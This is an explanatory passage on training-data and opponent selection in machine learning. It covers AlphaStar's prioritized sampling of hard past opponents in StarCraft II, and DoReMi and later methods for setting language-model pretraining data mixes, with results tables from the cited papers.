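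### How AlphaStar chose its opponents

AlphaStar, a DeepMind system, learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II partly by playing against saved versions of itself. Each opponent is a task, and the hard tasks are the opponents that usually beat it. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that average performance is a poor goal in this game because strategies can form cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent can therefore win most of its games and still lose nearly every time to one particular strategy.

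The main agents played about half their games against past opponents chosen by a rule that favors hard ones. If agent A has probability x of beating opponent B, the chance of choosing B is

f(x) / (sum of f over all possible opponents).

The usual choice is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where a larger p puts more weight on the hardest opponents. An alternative is f(x) = x(1 − x), the formula for learnability. The table applies both rules to three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time.

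| Agent's win rate | f(x) | 1 − x | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Share of games | 7% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | Share of games | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | Share of games | 60% | 76% | 21% |

With p = 1, for example, the three values of f are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. They add up to 1.5, so the hardest opponent gets 0.9/1.5, or 60%, of the games. An opponent that the agent always beats gets no games under either rule.

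The usual rule can waste games on opponents that are much too strong, because an agent that nearly always loses learns little about which actions help. The alternative favors evenly matched opponents. Vinyals and colleagues used it for main agents that were struggling and for "main exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents.

They compared ways of choosing opponents in a simplified setup with one map and one pairing of the game's three races. In the next table, a higher rating means a stronger player. The last column shows the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

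| Opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, equally often | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hard ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half hard past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Favoring hard opponents raised the rating by 130 points, enough to win roughly 60% of games against the agent that chose past versions equally often, but it barely changed the lowest win rate. Adding past opponents to games against the current version raised the lowest win rate by 25 percentage points and the rating by only 21 points.

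Agents therefore seem to remember how to beat old strategies because they keep playing against them, whether or not the hard ones come up more often. Training against a mix of the current version and past versions chosen equally often would have tested this directly. In a more detailed analysis, Vinyals and colleagues found that favoring hard opponents also made the population of agents harder to exploit than choosing past opponents equally often did.

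Creating new hard opponents had a larger effect. Adding the main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding other exploiters that targeted weaknesses in the whole population raised it to 1,824.

The full system trained for 44 days and reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. It also depended on human game recordings, a new network design and several other techniques, so this result doesn't show how much the choice of opponents contributed. The result also doesn't show whether people could exploit AlphaStar, because it played under anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues note that the games did not directly measure how it would hold up against opponents who could play it repeatedly.

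### DoReMi and the pretraining mix

Language models first learn to predict text from a mix of sources, such as web pages, books and computer code. Trying many mixes on a large model would be very expensive. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO on a small model to choose the mix for a large one:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mix.
2. Train a second model of the same size with group DRO, treating each source as a group and raising the weights of sources on which this model does worse than the reference model.
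3. Average each source's weight over the whole of this training run.
4. Train the large model in the ordinary way, drawing from each source in proportion to its average weight.

Excess loss is the difference between the two small models' losses. It applies the idea behind reducible loss to whole sources instead of single examples. Using raw loss instead would favor inherently unpredictable text, such as lists of random numbers, even though training can't make it more predictable.

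Xie and colleagues tested whether subtracting the reference model's loss matters. With 280-million-parameter models, favoring the sources with the highest raw loss, or those on which the reference model had the lowest loss, gave lower accuracy than DoReMi.

The main test of DoReMi used The Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. DoReMi used two models with 280 million parameters to set the mix of sources for a model with 8 billion. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation needed to train the large one. Compared with The Pile's default mix, DoReMi's mix raised the large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tests by 6.5 percentage points. With DoReMi's mix, the model reached the default's final accuracy in 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000.

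The large model also predicted text from all 22 sources better, including those that DoReMi had cut sharply. General web text rose from 11% to 61% of the training data, while scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable sources need few examples, that almost random ones offer little to learn, and that training on sources in between also helps with the rest.

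The chosen mix, however, changed with the size of the small models. When they had a billion parameters instead of 280 million, DoReMi favored a different collection of web pages, and the 8-billion-parameter model gained less. The billion-parameter model trained with group DRO was worse than an ordinary one on all 22 sources. Xie and colleagues think reweighting the loss worked less well at that size than drawing examples in the new proportions.

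With the amount of training held fixed, the new mix did better than the default in these comparisons. But the default was a rule-of-thumb choice, so other simple mixes might have done as well as the new one. On a different collection with eight sources, the mix from one round of DoReMi gave only about the same accuracy as an equal mix. A second round, starting from the first round's mix, produced one that matched a mix tuned on the test tasks.

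### Comparisons with simple mixes

*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared DoReMi with using equal shares of every source, on six combinations of data. The results are perplexities averaged over the sources, and lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. The last column shows the paper's method, which keeps adjusting the mix during training.

| Sources | Equal shares | DoReMi | Aioli |
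|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | 16.2 | 16.3 |
| GitHub, C4 web text | 36.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | 47.0 | 46.8 |
| arXiv, books, StackExchange | 35.1 | 34.7 | 34.9 |
| Web text, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | 48.5 | 41.4 |
| All seven sources | 26.4 | 27.1 | 26.2 |

DoReMi was slightly better than equal shares on three combinations and much worse on two. No earlier method in the tests beat equal shares every time.

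Chen and colleagues trace part of the problem to an assumption that training on one source improves performance only on that source. In one of their measurements, training on arXiv papers lowered the loss on arXiv by 0.249 and on StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, by 0.025, for a total of 0.274. Training on StackExchange lowered its own loss by 0.224 and the loss on arXiv by 0.058, for a larger total of 0.282. When they fitted the same data without any transfer between sources, arXiv appeared to warrant the larger share of training.

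This test isn't entirely fair to DoReMi, which is designed to minimize the worst excess loss rather than average perplexity. The models also had only 160 million parameters, and the reference model was trained on equal amounts of data from each source. The reference mix can matter a great deal. In the largest runs in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025), DoReMi's loss on programming problems was 3.74 with an equal reference mix, 1.20 with a mix proportional to the sizes of the sources, and 1.19 with the mix used to train an existing language model.

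More recent results are also mixed. *DataFlex* (2026) found that models trained with DoReMi predicted text better overall than models trained on a fixed mix. DoReMi also raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.45 points to 25.6%. Guessing would give about the same score, so the gain is weak evidence of greater knowledge. *Topic Over Source* (2025) found that sorting text by topic worked better than sorting it by source, and that a simple hand-made mix of topics beat more complex methods.

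Developers still work on choosing their mixes, often for goals other than improving the hardest source. According to *Topic Over Source*, the developers of Llama 3.1 found that reducing topics that dominate the web, such as entertainment, made the model more capable. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) searches for a mix that helps a model do well on validation questions from chosen tests, and uses DoReMi as a baseline. In *Olmix*, Chen, Lo and colleagues (2026) developed a framework for choosing mixes throughout a model's development and tested it at scale for OLMo 3, a language model from the research institute Ai2.
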